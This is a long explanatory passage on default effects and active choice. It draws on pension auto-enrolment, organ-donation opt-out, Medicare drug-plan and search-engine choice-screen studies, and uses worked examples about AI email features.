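In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and Sunstein also required that opting out be easy and cheap. Otherwise people may keep the default because leaving is too much trouble, rather than because they want to delegate the choice. Even when opting out is easy, people don't always want to delegate. When Sunstein asked about "predictive shopping", in which a seller uses data on past purchases to choose for the customer, most respondents preferred to choose for themselves.

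### When a default beats making everyone choose

*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) works out when a well-meaning planner should set a default and when to make people choose. Its example is the 401(k), a US workplace pension plan in which employees save part of their salary.

Each employee has an ideal savings rate, *s*, and starts at a default rate, *d*. The effort of switching varies from one period to the next, so it can make sense to wait until switching is easier. Until they switch, employees lose *L* = *κ*(*s* − *d*)² per period, where *κ* sets the size of the loss. Doubling the distance between the default and the ideal rate quadruples the loss.

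Employees also procrastinate. They multiply all future costs by *β*, a number between 0 and 1, when they compare them with the effort of switching today. If *β* is 0.5, a $100 loss next month counts for only $50 now. They switch only when the effort falls below some cutoff, and their expected total loss, *φ*, is:

*φ* = P(switch) × average effort when they switch + P(wait) × (*L* + *φ*)

The planner knows how ideal rates vary across the workforce but not which rate is ideal for any given employee, and tries to minimise employees' total losses. The planner counts future losses in full, because employees would want that for any policy that starts next month.

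Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plan offers rates of 4%, 6% and 8%. Switching takes effort worth between $20 and $100, with every amount equally likely each month. A rate two points from the employee's ideal costs $40 a month, and a rate four points away costs $160. *β* is 0.5.

An employee whose default is two points off will switch in any month when the effort of switching is below $60, which is half of all months. Waiting costs $40 for that month and an expected $80 after that, but the employee gives these costs half weight, so the $120 feels like $60. The $80 is made up of $40 of effort, the average when they do switch, and $40 for the one month they spend on average at the wrong rate. If the employer had made them choose in the first month, they would have lost only $60, the average effort across all months. An employee whose default is four points off switches at once because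 waiting is so expensive, and also loses $60 on average. A slightly wrong default can therefore do more harm than a badly wrong one.

The best policy then depends on how much employees differ and how badly they procrastinate. The last three columns show the average loss per employee.

| Employees who want 4%, 6% and 8% | *β* | Default of 6% | Default of 4% | Active choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 90%, 5% | 0.5 | **$8** | $75 | $60 |
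| 32%, 36%, 32% | 0.5 | $51 | **$48** | $60 |
| 32%, 36%, 32% | 0.2 | $100 | $109 | **$60** |

In the first row, employees' needs are so similar that a 6% default is best by a wide margin. Making everyone choose would inconvenience 90% of employees with no benefit.

In the second row, the 4% default does better than the 6% default, even though more people want to leave it. Carroll and colleagues call this an offset default, one deliberately set to one side. It suits employees who want 8% so poorly that they switch immediately, while those who want 4% need do nothing. Thaler and Sunstein had suggested that a good default minimises the number of people who opt out, and the offset default is an exception to that rule.

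In the third row, employees give future costs only a fifth of their full weight, and even those for whom the default is four points off tend to put off switching. Active choice is now best because it prevents this delay. An employer could also prevent it by setting a default so bad that everyone switches at once, but requiring employees to fill in a form by a deadline seems kinder.

Carroll and colleagues assume that employees' ideal rates are spread evenly over a continuous range, so almost nobody's ideal is exactly the default. Under that assumption, active choice is always best when procrastination is severe enough (a low enough *β*). When procrastination is milder, the best default is in the middle if employees want similar rates and off to one side if they don't.

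### A company that made its staff choose

Carroll and colleagues also had data from a large US financial company that had used active choice without intending an experiment. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the pension plan. The company then moved to a telephone system, and anyone who didn't call stayed out.

Three months after starting, 69% of employees hired in early to mid-1997 had joined, compared with 41% of those hired in the same months of 1998. The later group took 30 months to reach 69%. After 42 months, the gap had shrunk from 28 percentage points to 5.

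The company hadn't assigned people to the two systems at random, and it added loans and new investment funds to the plan at the same time. Carroll and colleagues think these additions made the plan more attractive. If so, the form's effect was larger than 28 points. The company treated a missing form as a refusal, which was an unadvertised default, but only about 5% of employees failed to return the form.

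Many employees who stayed out at first under the telephone system therefore seem to have been putting off a decision rather than leaving it to the employer. The deadline doesn't appear to have made people careless, because employees who had to choose at the start picked, on average, savings rates close to those of similar colleagues who had been on the telephone system for 30 months.

### Influence that bypasses reasoning

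The philosophers Hausman and Welch objected in 2010 that nudges leave people's options open but "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing" (quoted in Gingerich 2015). They considered a nudge as much of a threat to liberty, at first sight, as open coercion, to the extent that it is an attempt to undermine people's control over their own deliberation. They also considered it paternalistic to exploit people's psychological foibles, even for their own benefit (quoted in Collins 2018, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*).

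If this is right, making it easy to opt out isn't enough. An employer who enrols staff automatically because they are likely to procrastinate relies on a weakness, and the staff haven't weighed any reasons for joining.

One reply is that forced choices also intrude on autonomy. Bioethics Today's article argues that forced choices use up people's limited mental bandwidth, leaving less for what they would rather think about. This reply fits Dworkin's idea of autonomy, but it doesn't help with people who never noticed the default.

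Another reply comes from the pension data. Most new employees joined the plan when they had to choose, so Carroll and colleagues conclude that automatic enrolment doesn't work mainly by "tricking" people into it. Employers can therefore defend automatic enrolment by pointing to what staff do when asked. But the defence has to be made separately for each default. If 90% of users keep an AI feature that is on by default but only 25% would pick it if they had to choose, the provider can't use the same argument.

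Active choice isn't neutral either. Carroll and colleagues describe it as a weaker kind of paternalism because it makes people think about a problem without presupposing the answer.

### What the setter has to know

Someone who delegates to a default setter needs the setter to have a fair idea of what they want. In the model, the planner at least knows how ideal savings rates vary across the workforce. A real employer might estimate this from the choices of staff who have had plenty of time to switch.

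For some decisions, whoever sets the default may know more than the person it affects. Households are often bad at choosing investment funds, for example, and many employees treat the default fund as advice even when the employer doesn't mean it that way. But employees seem to know roughly how much they should save. In a survey that Carroll and colleagues cite, they put their ideal savings rate at 14% of income on average, close to what many financial experts would recommend, and two-thirds knew they were saving too little. Carroll and colleagues therefore suggest requiring employees to choose how much to save but letting them leave the choice of fund to a default.

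Some US employers tried a version of this called Quick Enrollment. In one form, staff chose a savings rate on a website and could accept a preselected mix of investments. In another, they signed a postcard with the rate and investments already filled in. Enrolment rose by 10 to 25 percentage points compared with ordinary opt-in, although employees still had to act to join.

Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, raised a deeper problem with Thaler and Sunstein's practice of judging a nudge by people's "purified" preferences, roughly what they would want without errors in their reasoning. Behavioural economists have found that people often have no stable ranking of their options. If so, the person setting the default may have no preference to discover and may only be guessing at a choice that could have gone several ways.

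The savings data count somewhat against this, since employees chose similar rates with and without a deadline. But these are averages, so they can't show that any individual would have chosen the same rate both times. The objection is probably stronger for features that people have never used.

### When choices depend on the default

Even if people's preferences are stable, their behaviour may not reveal how much they lose by switching. Suppose an employee acts as if switching costs $2,000, and so keeps a default when another rate would be worth $500 more to them. If the effort and worry of switching really are that bad, the employee is right to stay, and forcing them to switch would leave them $1,500 worse off. If the real cost is $100, staying leaves them $400 worse off, but the employer sees the same behaviour in both cases.

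Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, call the $2,000 an "as-if" cost, *γ*. The part that makes people worse off is *πγ*, where *π* is between 0 and 1. The value of *π* is 1 if people rationally avoid the effort of switching and 0 if it never occurs to them to switch. Economists can estimate *γ* from people's choices, but they can't determine *π* from choices alone.

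They applied this to a company's pension plan, first assuming that employees who chose a savings rate chose well. If less than 8% of the as-if cost was real, which was about $160 for the median employee, the best policy was to get people to choose. Above that, the best policy was the default that the fewest employees would leave, which was the rate that earned the largest employer contribution. If employees save too little even when they choose for themselves, the case for a fairly high default is stronger.

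In 2015, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov estimated the best pension default under several explanations of why people keep the default, and it hardly changed. According to Goldin and Reck, this is expected if the planner can only choose among defaults and preferences are reasonably regular. If the planner can also require an active choice, the explanation matters a great deal. An employer who doesn't know why people keep a default may therefore be able to find the best one, but can't tell whether to have one at all.

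### Telling delegation from drift

A person who delegates and a person who drifts both leave the default in place. To delegate, a person must be at least somewhat aware that there is a decision and that someone else is making it. They needn't think about every setting. Someone who buys a phone and accepts all its settings has delegated in a general way, but it would be a stretch to say they had also agreed to something unexpected, such as software that starts answering their email. Their knowledge can also go out of date if the company changes a default, as the maker of one AI coding agent did in August 2026.

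But being aware of a default isn't enough to make keeping it a form of delegation. Carroll and colleagues looked at 1,503 employees who hadn't joined their pension plan and had received a survey about it. Of the 123 who answered, and so must have thought about the plan, 3.3% joined in the next four months, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't answer. Similarly, the people in the search engine experiment who never got round to leaving Bing were closer to putting off a decision than to delegating it.

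People must also be able to reverse the decision while it still matters. Thaler and Sunstein's easy exit lets people change the setting, but doesn't always let them undo what has happened in the meantime. A user can turn off automatic replies in seconds, but can't unsend a reply that has already offended a client. Delegating is therefore more reasonable when mistakes are small or easy to spot and undo.

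Finally, the setter's aims must be close enough to the user's. Carroll and colleagues' planner wants only to reduce employees' losses. A fund manager who earns a percentage of all savings might prefer the highest rate on offer. In the first row of the table, a default of 8% would cost employees $75 on average, compared with $8 for the planner's choice. Choosing for themselves would cost only $60, so they would be better off not delegating.

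## How large default effects are

The 65-point effect in the automatic replies example is invented. In real studies, default effects range from slightly below zero to about 70 percentage points, and their size depends heavily on which outcome the researchers measure.

The size of default effects bears on all three views. If the setter makes the decision, effects should be large and lasting. If users keep the decision, effects should be small or fade as people work out what they want and act on it. Large effects are also consistent with the delegation view, as long as people don't go on losing much from a default that suits them badly. Retirement saving and organ donation are useful tests because researchers have followed both well beyond the first choice.

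### Retirement saving

In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Madrian and Shea studied a large US company that had begun enrolling new staff in its 401(k) pension plan unless they opted out. Among employees with 3 to 15 months' service, participation rose from 37% to 86%, a default effect of 49 percentage points. About three-quarters of the participants hired under the new system saved exactly the preset 3% of pay, although most earlier participants had chosen to save more.

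In *Smaller than We Thought*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) looked beyond participation and tried to measure how much extra money stays in retirement accounts. They compared 62,430 people who joined nine US companies in the year after an automatic policy began with 55,937 who joined in the year before. Some of the companies introduced automatic enrolment, some introduced auto-escalation, and some introduced both. Auto-escalation raises an employee's savings rate by 1% of pay each year unless the employee opts out.

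The researchers estimated that the policies raised annual saving by 2.6% of income when they projected from the first year and assumed, as earlier work had suggested, that 85% of staff would accept escalation. The estimate fell to 0.6% of income when they counted everything that happened later.

At one company, automatic enrolment raised participation by 72 percentage points in the fourth month. But the default contribution rate was only 2% of pay, so total contributions, including the employer's, rose by 1.6% of income among current staff. About a fifth of the new recruits had already left.

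Much of the remaining gap closed because people who had not been automatically enrolled started saving or raised their rates. Employees changed their settings more than the standard picture of passive savers suggests. At the companies that introduced only automatic enrolment, about half of the employees still there after five years had changed their savings rate at least twice since the initial deadline, whether or not the company had automatically enrolled them.

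Between 43% and 90% of new staff, depending on the company, also left within five years, and many forfeited employer contributions by leaving early. On average, leavers took 42% of their balances in cash. At the four companies that introduced only automatic enrolment, these withdrawals reduced the estimated gain more than later choices of savings rate did. The gain was 2.0% of income when projected from the first year, 1.5% after accounting for five years of choices and the forfeited contributions, and 0.7% after also accounting for withdrawals (0.6% when adjusted for differences between the two groups of employees).

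Auto-escalation was less popular than expected. Across 21 plans, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Plans run by the investment company Vanguard had higher rates, 60% to 63%, still well below 85%.

A default can have a sizeable effect even when few people keep it. At one company, 30% of staff accepted the first default increase in their savings rate, while only 3% of those hired before the policy raised their rate by the same amount on the equivalent date, an effect of about 27 percentage points that month. But over the following years, average savings rates rose at a similar pace in both groups, so most of those who accepted would probably have saved more anyway.

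Nine companies are a small sample, and the long-run estimate assumes that people behave in their next job as they did in this one. But *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) also found that the gains from automatic enrolment were large after 12 months and modest after 36. And 0.6% of income is not trivial, since at the enrolment-only companies it was 19% of what the earlier recruits saved on the same measure.

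These averages also don't show who follows a default. Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate*, studied an employer that preset an unusually high rate and matched only contributions above it, so 12% was probably a poor choice for most staff. Employees who stayed at 12% earned about a third less than expected from the relationship between income and savings rates among their colleagues. This counts against the view that users still make the decision themselves, because some of the people who stayed probably had the most to gain from changing their rate.

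### Organ donation

The most famous default effect comes from organ donation. In a 2003 article, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared consent rates across Europe. The rates were between 4% and 28% in four opt-in countries, and between 86% and almost 100% in the opt-out countries.

The opt-in figures count people who had registered as donors, while the opt-out figures count everyone who had not objected, including people who had never thought about it. The near-100% rates therefore measure how many people kept the default, and are weak evidence of how many wanted to donate.

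Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment in which 161 people imagined moving to a new state and could change their donor status with a click. Under opt-in, 42% ended up as donors, compared with 82% under opt-out and 79% when there was no default and they had to choose. Nearly all of the 40-point gap between the two defaults came from opt-in, which lowered the donor rate by 37 points relative to no default, while opt-out raised it by only 3.

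Actual donations differed far less than recorded consent. After adjusting for religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that opt-out raised the number of deceased donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, or about 16%. Few people die in circumstances that make donation possible, and in most countries relatives make the final decision.

Later comparisons between countries have produced conflicting results. *An international comparison of deceased and living organ donation/transplant rates* (Shepherd, O'Carroll and Ferguson, 2014) examined 48 countries over 13 years and found more deceased donors under opt-out but more living donors under opt-in. A comparison by Arshad and colleagues, cited in *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations* (2025), found no advantage for opt-out.

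Countries with different laws also differ in other ways, so following countries that changed their law is more informative. Güntürkün and colleagues compared six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in. The table gives the estimated change in annual donors per million people.

| Country | Deceased donors | Living donors |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | +5.2 | −4.9 |
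| Wales | +4.9 | −3.6 |
| Netherlands | +1.6 | −2.2 |
| Scotland | −0.6 | −5.6 |
| Slovakia | −0.7 | −3.8 |
| England | −3.3 | −7.4 |
| Average | +1.2 | −4.6 |

The average rise in deceased donors was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.1), but the average fall in living donors was. In the researchers' surveys and experiments, people under opt-out were more likely to think the supply of organs was already sufficient, which may explain why fewer volunteered. But England, Scotland and the Netherlands switched to opt-out during the Covid-19 pandemic, so their results are harder to interpret than those for Wales and Argentina.

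Jansen, Wind and colleagues (2026), in *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation*, show that relatives can override the default. In England, they have refused in more than half of the cases where the law presumed consent. Many families thought the decision was theirs, rather than one the dead person had already made by not objecting. The share of families agreeing to donation fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, though a government-commissioned evaluation concluded that the new law was unlikely to be the cause. England had 1,432 deceased donors in 2019 and 1,207 in 2025.

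The Netherlands asked every adult to register a choice about organ donation and recorded "no objection" for those who didn't reply. By January 2026, 34% had registered a yes, 31% had registered a no, 24% were recorded as having no objection, and the rest had left the decision to someone else. Families agreed to donation more often than before the change, partly because doctors no longer approached many families of people who had registered a no. The consent rate across all potential donors was about 35% both before and after the change.

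So the setter had much more power over the register than over donation. A legislature can change the recorded status of millions of people overnight, but relatives who don't regard silence as a decision will decide about donation themselves.

### What the average effect means

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results with 73,675 participants in total. It included only studies that compared opt-in with opt-out, which for a yes-or-no choice is the default effect as defined earlier. The average effect was *d* = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

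Cohen's *d* puts results measured in different units on a common scale. For amounts, such as a savings rate, it is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If savings rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a *d* of 0.68 means the default moves the average by about 2.7 points.

For yes-or-no choices, Jachimowicz and colleagues calculated *d* from the shares of people choosing the option under each default:

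*d* = 2 arcsin √*p*(opt-out) − 2 arcsin √*p*(opt-in)

The same *d* can therefore represent different changes in the share of people who choose an option. A *d* of 0.68 could be a rise from 33% to 67%, from 10% to 38%, or from 1% to 18%. The invented email example, where the shares are 90% and 25%, has a *d* of 1.45, about twice the average. In the 38 sets of results with a yes-or-no outcome, the average default effect was 27 percentage points.

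The confidence interval shows uncertainty about the average effect, and the effect of a new default could easily fall outside it. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative. About 98% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance in who took part. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and probably smaller ones on environmental choices, but most of the variation remained unexplained after the researchers accounted for the subject, the setting and the likely psychological causes.

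The size of a default effect may depend partly on how much time people have to think. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) report four experiments in which presetting the desired action helped more when people had to decide quickly. When people had longer, the advantage was trivial or absent, though the paper notes that earlier writers had called default effects "law-like". If this holds for software, a default setting that appears while someone is rushing to finish an email should have a larger effect than the same setting shown when they have time to think.

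### Publication bias

Journals are more likely to publish a striking result than a null one, so the average effect in published studies may be too high. This problem has damaged the wider literature on nudges (light-touch changes to how choices are presented, including defaults).

In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects of nudges and reported an average *d* of 0.43. Two teams then reanalysed the data with corrections for publication bias. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging* (2026), one team got an average of −0.01 and the other got 0.04. The second estimate is from *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022).

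The pooled studies covered very different techniques, from reminders to defaults, so the research-methods blog Data Colada criticised the average as meaningless. Maier and colleagues themselves wrote that effects varied in almost every category, so some nudges might work even if the average one doesn't (quoted in PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging*). Their near-zero result is a good reason to distrust published averages, but it doesn't give a good estimate of what a default does.

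DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided much of the problem by obtaining every trial run by two of the largest US nudge units, teams that test such measures for governments. The average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points in these 126 trials, which covered 23 million people, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the difference. Choi and colleagues note that the comparison leaves out nudges that change a default. It therefore can't show that the 27-point average for defaults should shrink in the same proportion.

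Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their data for publication bias. One standard method suggested that eight studies with larger-than-average effects were missing, and adding estimates for them raised *d* to 0.80. A second test found no significant bias. Both methods are unreliable when results vary as much as these do, so they don't establish that 0.80 is the correct figure or that the published average is unbiased.

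The pension records are stronger evidence because they cover whole cohorts of employees and the early effects are far too large to be due to chance. Some selection is still possible. Choi and colleagues found some of the automatic policies by looking for sudden jumps in the number of employees at one savings rate, so they may have missed policies that had little effect.

The newest syntheses still don't show that nudges in general work. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reached a similar conclusion to Maier and colleagues after correcting for publication bias. Their finding also covers a broad class of measures rather than defaults specifically. Settling the question for defaults would require a complete record of the defaults an organisation had tried, including those that had no effect.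 Software companies that test settings on random samples of users could have such records.

### From a setting to its results

In both retirement saving and organ donation, the default had its largest effect on the status it set directly. The effect shrank when people later opted in or out, or when someone had to make a further decision before that status had any practical result.

Counting the accounts that have a software feature switched on is like counting the people enrolled in a pension. Suppose an AI drafting tool is on for 900 of 1,000 users under opt-out and for 250 of 1,000 under opt-in. If 200 of the 250 who would turn it on themselves use it every week, but only 65 of the 650 who follow the default do, weekly use is 26.5% under opt-out and 20% under opt-in. The default effect is 65 percentage points on the setting but only 6.5 on weekly use. That gap in use could narrow if more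 of the opt-in group discovered the tool over the following months.

Automatic replies are different because they need no further decision from the user. If the feature is on, messages go out, so the full 65-point effect can reach other people on the first day. Users who later switch it off stop only future messages. The pension and donation results are therefore a better guide to AI features that wait for the user than to those that act on their own.

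## Why people leave defaults in place

A 65-point default effect could have several causes. The 650 people who follow the default might find the setting too much trouble to change, or might never have thought about it. They might dislike giving up what they have, or know too little about the alternative to want it. Each cause gives whoever sets the default a different amount of power, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

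### A simple model of switching

Allcott and colleagues built their search engine experiment around a model in which people leave a default only if they are paying attention to the choice and expect to gain more from switching than it costs them. In simplified form:

share who leave = (1 − *φ*) × P(*g* > *c*)

*φ* is the share of people who never consider the choice, *g* is the monthly gain someone expects from the alternative, and *c* is the switching cost per month. Switching takes effort once, but the gain recurs every month, so the model spreads the cost over time. If that effort is worth $20 and people value each month at 90% of the one before, *c* is $20 × (1 − 0.9), or $2.

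Suppose 1,000 people use the drafting tool that came with their email program. A rival tool would be worth $3 a month more to 300 of them, $5 more to 200 and $10 more to 100. The other 400 are better off keeping the one they have. Four in ten people in each group never consider the choice, and *c* is $2. Nobody has tried the rival, and everyone undervalues it by $4 a month.

Only the last 100 expect to gain more than $2, and 60 of them are paying attention. So 60 people switch, although 600 would benefit.

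| Obstacles removed | People who switch |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Switching cost | 180 |
| Inattention | 100 |
| Mistaken beliefs | 360 |
| Switching cost and inattention | 300 |
| All three | 600 |

A choice screen is a form of active choice, so it removes the effort of switching and the inattention that keep people on the default. In this example, it gets 300 people to switch. Another 300 would benefit from switching but keep the default because they wrongly think the rival is worse.

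Switching costs limit how much worse a default can be before users leave it. If the $2 cost were the only obstacle, nobody would keep a tool that was more than $2 a month worse for them. The provider would settle small matters and users would settle the rest. That fits the view that users keep the decision, unless the provider can raise the cost. Inattention sets no such limit, because the four in ten who never consider the choice would stay even if the rival were worth $100 a month more.

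### Whether people leave defaults that hurt them

*The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2023) tests whether people change the defaults that matter to them. It uses data from Medicare Part D, the US drug insurance programme for older people, which gives new members on low incomes a randomly chosen plan unless they pick another. These members can switch in any month, and for them the plans differ mainly in which drugs they cover.

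Only 16% of new members rejected the default plan at the start, and after five years only 45% had ever made a choice of their own. The programme also randomly reassigns some existing members, and some of them ended up with plans that covered few of the drugs they took. Members with one of the worst-fitting plans cut their drug consumption by 12.6%, compared with 4.3% for those whose plans fitted better. Yet members with the worst-fitting plans were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to make an active choice than those with the best-fitting plans.

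Switching costs could explain this only if about 3% of members faced no cost and 92% faced a cost above $1,040, with hardly anyone in between. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues found this implausible but couldn't rule it out, so they also looked at people who had faced random reassignment more than once. If fixed costs held people back, only about 4% should have chosen actively on some occasions and not on others, but 26.5% did. They estimate that about two-thirds of the variation in attention came from temporary changes within the same person.

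Inattention seems to be partly a temporary state that an event can interrupt. According to EMARKETER's *DuckDuckGo rides anti-AI backlash as Google Search shifts toward genAI*, US installs of DuckDuckGo's app rose by an average of 18.1% week over week in late May 2026, after Google made its search page the starting point for AI services. DuckDuckGo was growing from a low base, with only 1.74% of the US market in April.

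The Medicare results strongly support the view that the default settles the outcome. Members had the right to switch plans, an official tool for comparing them and a good reason to use it. But it would be odd to say the government decided which drugs they could get, because it had assigned their plans at random. As with the carmaker that accidentally preset its cheapest options, a default can take a decision away from someone without anyone else making it.

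Not paying attention can also be sensible. In *Defaults and Attention*, Caplin and Martin (2012) describe a "drop-out effect", in which people accept a default without examining it because they expect it to be good. Their experiment found this effect, using decision time to measure attention. In *The Double Dividend of Nudges*, Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch (2024) gave people two tasks at once and found that a good default in one had benefits beyond that task. Both results fit the delegation view, provided people have some reason to trust the default, which they don't when a drug plan is randomly assigned.

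### Reluctance to give up what one has

People may also keep a default because losses weigh more heavily on them than gains of the same size, a tendency called loss aversion. Suppose a rival drafting tool has features worth $10 a month that someone's current tool lacks, and the current tool has features worth $7 a month that the rival lacks. If they count losses double, switching feels like gaining $10 and losing $14, so they stay. If the rival had been the default, leaving it would feel like gaining $7 and losing $20, so they would stay with the rival.

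Loss aversion can lead people to keep a default even if they think carefully and switching takes no effort. They do make a decision, but whoever set the default chose which features they would see as losses. Loss aversion therefore gives some support both to the view that users decide and to the view that whoever set the default does. A choice screen wouldn't remove this effect for existing users, who already have something to lose.

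In the Medicare data, attachment to the current plan seems to matter little. When a plan's price rises just above the government subsidy, the default for many members changes from staying in the plan to moving to a random one. This change raised the rate of switching from almost zero to 97%. Members could have kept their old plan for as little as $2 a month, so few can have been both strongly attached to it and aware that they were about to lose it.

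### The search engine experiment

In March and April 2024, Allcott and colleagues recruited Americans who searched with Google or Bing in Chrome or Edge on a computer. The 2,354 participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. The final analysis covers 1,461 people, because some dropped out and others searched too little or had no consistent search engine. About 96% of them used Google.

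The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups:

| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share while they paid | Bing's share later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (52 people) | Showed them how to change their bookmarks | – | 1% |
| Active choice (149) | Asked them to choose a default and showed them how to set it | – | 2.5% |
| Default change (136) | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone | 73% | 40% |
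| Switch bonus (385) | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose a default | 60% | 22% |

Another 674 people in the switch bonus group saw a version of Bing that the researchers had altered.

Only 1.2% of the active choice group switched to Bing, so very few people had been staying on Google against their wishes because of inattention or the effort of switching.

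Comparing this group with the switch bonus group shows the effect of experience. Both groups chose freely, but many people in the switch bonus group had just used Bing for two weeks. Bing's later share was 22% in that group, compared with 2.5% in the first. Google users who took the $10 also rated Bing more highly afterwards, closing about a third of the gap they had seen between the two engines.

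For some participants, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results. These participants rated Bing lower than others did, and the ratings suggest that before trying Bing, Google users had expected its results to be almost as bad as the reversed ones. The reversal reduced Bing's later share by only 3.4 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

Experience might have worked through habit rather than learning, since 57% of those who chose to keep Bing said they had got used to it. Loss aversion could also have contributed, because Bing was now what they had. But Bing users who had been paid to try Google ended up using it for 16% of their searches, compared with 18% for Bing users who had only been asked to choose. If two weeks' use were enough to create an attachment, the first figure should have been higher. With only about 30 people in each group, this is weak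 evidence against habit.

Nobody asked people in the default change group to choose again. Of those who switched, 66% were still using Bing after one week, 60% after two weeks, and 46% after two months. Of those still using it after two months, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered.

Allcott and colleagues fit the model to these results and estimate that 34% of users are persistently inattentive (95% confidence interval: 20% to 41%) and that the switching cost is less than half a cent per two weeks. They infer that the cost is this low because many Google users were close to indifferent, so even a small cost would have kept many of them from switching, yet few switched when the researchers removed it.

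People varied in how much they had to be paid to use Bing. An offer of $1 gave Bing 31% of searches over the two weeks, but $25 raised its share only to 74%. The median Chrome user would need $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after trying it. Even this 21-cent drop matters because so many people are nearly indifferent about which search engine they use.

Switching is probably harder for many people outside the experiment. Participants in the default change group had learned how to change the setting only two days before they were free to change it back. The researchers note that switching may also be harder on phones, which they didn't study. Their participants regularly took paid surveys, and were younger, richer and better educated than US adults overall.

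Three of the five researchers, Allcott, Castillo and Musolff, used to work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied data from Bing. Gentzkow has been a litigation consultant for Google and a member of a research group that Microsoft funds. In their summary for ProMarket, the researchers said Microsoft had no right to review the paper. They also registered their analysis plan before collecting data, so they had less room to pick favourable results.

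### A savings experiment in Afghanistan

Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, separated the causes of default effects by trying to get people to leave a default. They worked with Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, on a savings account for its staff. An open lottery assigned each of 949 employees a starting contribution of 0% or 5% of salary and a company match of 0%, 25% or 50% of what they saved. Employees could change their contribution by calling, texting or emailing the personnel department.

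After two months, the 5% default had raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as the 50% top-up. Employees knew that their default had been assigned at random, so they had little reason to treat it as a recommendation. This is close to the test proposed earlier for the argument that people follow defaults because they infer advice, and the result counts against that argument. Employees had to send a message rather than click to change their rate, but most knew how to do it.

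Inattention didn't explain much either. When the researchers texted employees their current rate and the number to call, only 6 of 224 changed it. A telephone consultation worked better, and 54 of the 469 people assigned to be offered one changed their rate. Of the 95 who asked the adviser to work out what they would save at different rates, 47 made a change, compared with 7 of the 200 who took the call but didn't ask. Those who asked may have been keener to change anyway, but the gap suggests that much of the difficulty was working out what to choose.

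People who gave more weight to immediate costs in a test with real money were more likely to stay at the default. One employee said he had meant to change his rate for six months but had never found time to think through the effect on his budget. *Defaults and cognitive effort* (Ortmann, Ryvkin and colleagues, 2023) found that people choosing insurance in an experiment were more likely to move away from the default if they spent longer deciding.

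Deciding whether to change a default takes effort that a simpler settings page can't remove. That effort could be a good reason to leave the choice to someone who knows more. But a lottery had set the default savings rate for Roshan's employees, and many who kept it seem to have been procrastinating.

Blumenstock and colleagues found little sign of loss aversion. If employees had mainly disliked losing take-home pay, those who started at 5% with no top-up should have stopped contributing, yet 36% of them stayed at exactly 5%. The researchers couldn't rule out that people become attached to both their current spending and saving, so any change feels like a loss.

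After six months, the company ended the top-ups and made everyone choose whether to keep saving. About 50% of those who had started at 5% said yes, compared with 40% of those who had started at 0%. As with Bing, people who had tried something because of a default were more likely to choose it later. The 5% group was also less likely to say they couldn't afford to save.

The required choice had a large effect of its own. Among employees who started at 0% with no top-up, only one of 161 joined in the first two months, but 34% of those still in the study signed up when they had to decide. Some may have changed their minds during the six months, but the contrast with the 1.2% of Google users who moved to Bing suggests that requiring a choice has the largest effect when people have been putting off something they already want.

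### What a choice screen can and can't return

Allcott and colleagues used their model to simulate several policies for the US desktop search market, treating it as a contest between Google and Bing. The last column gives their estimate of how much better or worse off the average user would be.

| Policy | Google's share | Gain or loss per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | – |
| Choice screen when people install Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
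| Bing as the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing for two weeks, then a choice screen in Chrome | 74.1% | +$0.06 |

Making Bing the default would take the most users from Google, but many of them would be inattentive people who strongly prefer Google. A delayed choice screen makes Bing the default for two weeks so that people can learn about it, then requires them to choose, so nobody stays with Bing by accident. Under this policy, Google's share falls slightly below the 75.8% the model predicts if everyone were attentive, well informed and able to switch without effort, mainly because the policy doesn't move Edge users from Bing to Google. The small gain from the policy assumes that people go through the two weeks with Bing only once every six years, when they replace their computer.

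The simulations also show why market share is a poor measure of how much control users regain. If Edge users, whose default is Bing, also had to choose a search engine, Google's overall share would rise only slightly, to 89.1%, but the average user would gain $5.47 a year, almost all because Edge users who preferred Google would switch to it. For Chrome users, the same choice is worth about 8 cents a year, since most would pick Google anyway.

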